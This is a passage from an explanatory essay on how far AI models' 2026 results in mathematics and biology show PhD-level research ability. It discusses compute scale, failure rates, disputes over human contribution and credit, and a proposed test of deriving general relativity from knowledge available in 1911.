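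Maynard had been less enthusiastic about the Navier-Stokes proof, saying it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting to help the field, according to Landymore's *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* (2026).

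OpenAI's October release caused even more anger because of its size. Williams called it a "DDoS attack" on mathematicians, comparing it to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. According to IBTimes UK (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the papers had "annihilated" the field he works in. He also worried that such releases would discourage young researchers. OpenAI changed its approach for its next results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026), it called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Williams and the two people who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis agreed to help.

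Fortnow thinks critics forget how badly people write proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a handwritten proof. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind it instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. People, too, can verify a proof without understanding it, and the first version of an important proof is often much worse than later ones.

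People can also make unreadable AI proofs readable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have explained an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. O'Donnell's version of the Exponential Time refutation is another example. In both cases people did some of the explaining that a university expects from a doctoral candidate, so the finished work is stronger evidence of what models and experts can do together than of what a model can do alone.

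### Unreleased models and failed attempts

Many of these results came from systems that the public can't use. In an announcement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said the model behind the Navier-Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, but a PhD student works alone for four or five years. A result on this scale is weak evidence of what one agent could do, and even weaker evidence of what a $20-a-month chatbot could do.

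Other results seem to have needed far fewer resources. According to Novaknown, Anthropic says its model found the faster 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". That many tokens would cost $700 at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output. The real cost may differ, and this figure excludes any money spent on unsuccessful problems, but the successful search was cheap compared with a doctoral student's salary.

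Released models have also helped make new discoveries. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had then helped reduce the bound to 186. A specialist would be pleased to publish this result, and customers can use the same model.

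Companies usually announce successes without listing the problems that their models failed to solve. For OpenAI's October release, however, Fortnow reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. If that rate covers the 372 solved problems, OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700. Someone who gave this system a major open problem would therefore usually not have received a solution.

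But 10% is an extraordinary success rate for major open problems. A doctoral student given one at random would almost certainly fail, which is why supervisors normally choose easier problems. A low success rate also doesn't make the successes less real. A sound proof checker won't accept a false theorem however many attempts are made, whereas a conference may eventually accept a weak paper by luck if someone submits enough of them.

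Collaborators of Google DeepMind tested its earlier system, AlphaEvolve, on less famous questions and published the failures too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the area might have obtained any one of the improvements with a few months' work. That is close to what people expect of a good doctoral student, though few students could do it in several areas of mathematics.

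In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant points, called zeros, lie where the hypothesis places all of them. Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2%. Failed research often produces useful results like this, which a count of solved problems would miss.

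### Whose discovery is it?

The developers describe very different divisions of labour between models and people:

| Result | Developer | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI | Cleaned up and improved the proof afterwards |
| Navier-Stokes | OpenAI | Directed about 10,000 agents |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI | Spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version |
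| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic | Nothing during the search, according to the company |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on |

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The proof is therefore poor evidence that Claude could have proved the hypothesis for someone with no training in mathematics. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to solve the problems.

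The model's contribution may also be less original than it looks. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Searching the literature is useful, but it isn't enough to earn a doctorate. According to the MIT Technology Review column, mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's September announcements later found the results less new than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. The column also cites a joint statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that technology companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate, and urged politicians to consult specialists instead of relying on press releases. The warning about incentives is sound, but the column came out before the October and November results, which are much harder to dismiss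 as old work.

The most serious accusation concerned Navier-Stokes. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. The two mathematicians published their own results on related problems, with Lean proofs, and in November they used Claude to prove a harder version of the Navier-Stokes result.

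The blogger Simon Willison (2026) raises a more general question from the dispute: if someone partly solves a Millennium problem with ChatGPT's help, could that work influence a later model's training and help someone else finish first? Outside researchers can't answer this because they don't know exactly what companies use to train their models.

A dispute over Anthropic's work in biology raises the same problem. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking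 controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, the agents may have found the same system independently. Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time, especially when they search similar data.

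These explanations have different implications for Claude's ability. If Claude found the system independently, the discovery is as impressive as if the Copenhagen team had never existed, even if the team deserves credit for finding it first. If Anthropic's biologists told the agents what to look for, Claude did the searching but people made the most important choice. If the unpublished work reached the model, the result might show little more than recall. A full record of the instructions and an independent check of the training data could help distinguish between these explanations.

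Biology has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, which could confirm the Riemann proof without anyone understanding it. Finding out what an enzyme does takes experiments, and by early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who rejects the "PhD" label for current models, has proposed a test that would rule out many of these explanations. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

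A model trained this way could not have learned the theory from its training data or from users. The test also covers a kind of originality that the mathematical results don't. Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, so the model had an exact statement to prove. Einstein had to work out what a theory of gravity should explain, and to replace the idea of gravity as a force with the idea of curved space and time. He took the geometry he needed from earlier mathematicians, including Riemann, so a model would not have to invent every tool to succeed.

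The test would be hard to run fairly. A single later textbook with the wrong date could give the answer away. A prompt could too: asking the model to describe gravity as curved space would give it the central idea, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would reveal which problem was worth solving. If the model produced thousands of theories, physicists today could pick out the right one because they already know it, but physicists in 1915 had no known answer to check against. A fairer version would require the model to choose its best theory and justify it with evidence from the time, such as the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

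A failure would be difficult to interpret. Much less text existed in 1911 than current models are trained on, so the model might fail because it had too little training text, not because models can't produce original ideas. To check this, researchers could test whether the same model can derive less revolutionary discoveries made in the years after 1911.

If a model did pass without hints from the testers, that would be very strong evidence that models can make conceptual breakthroughs in science. But it would be only one success, on a problem that physicists chose because they knew it had a beautiful answer. The test also demands far more than a doctorate does. Almost nobody with a PhD in physics could have discovered general relativity, so a model that failed might still do research as well as most physicists with PhDs.
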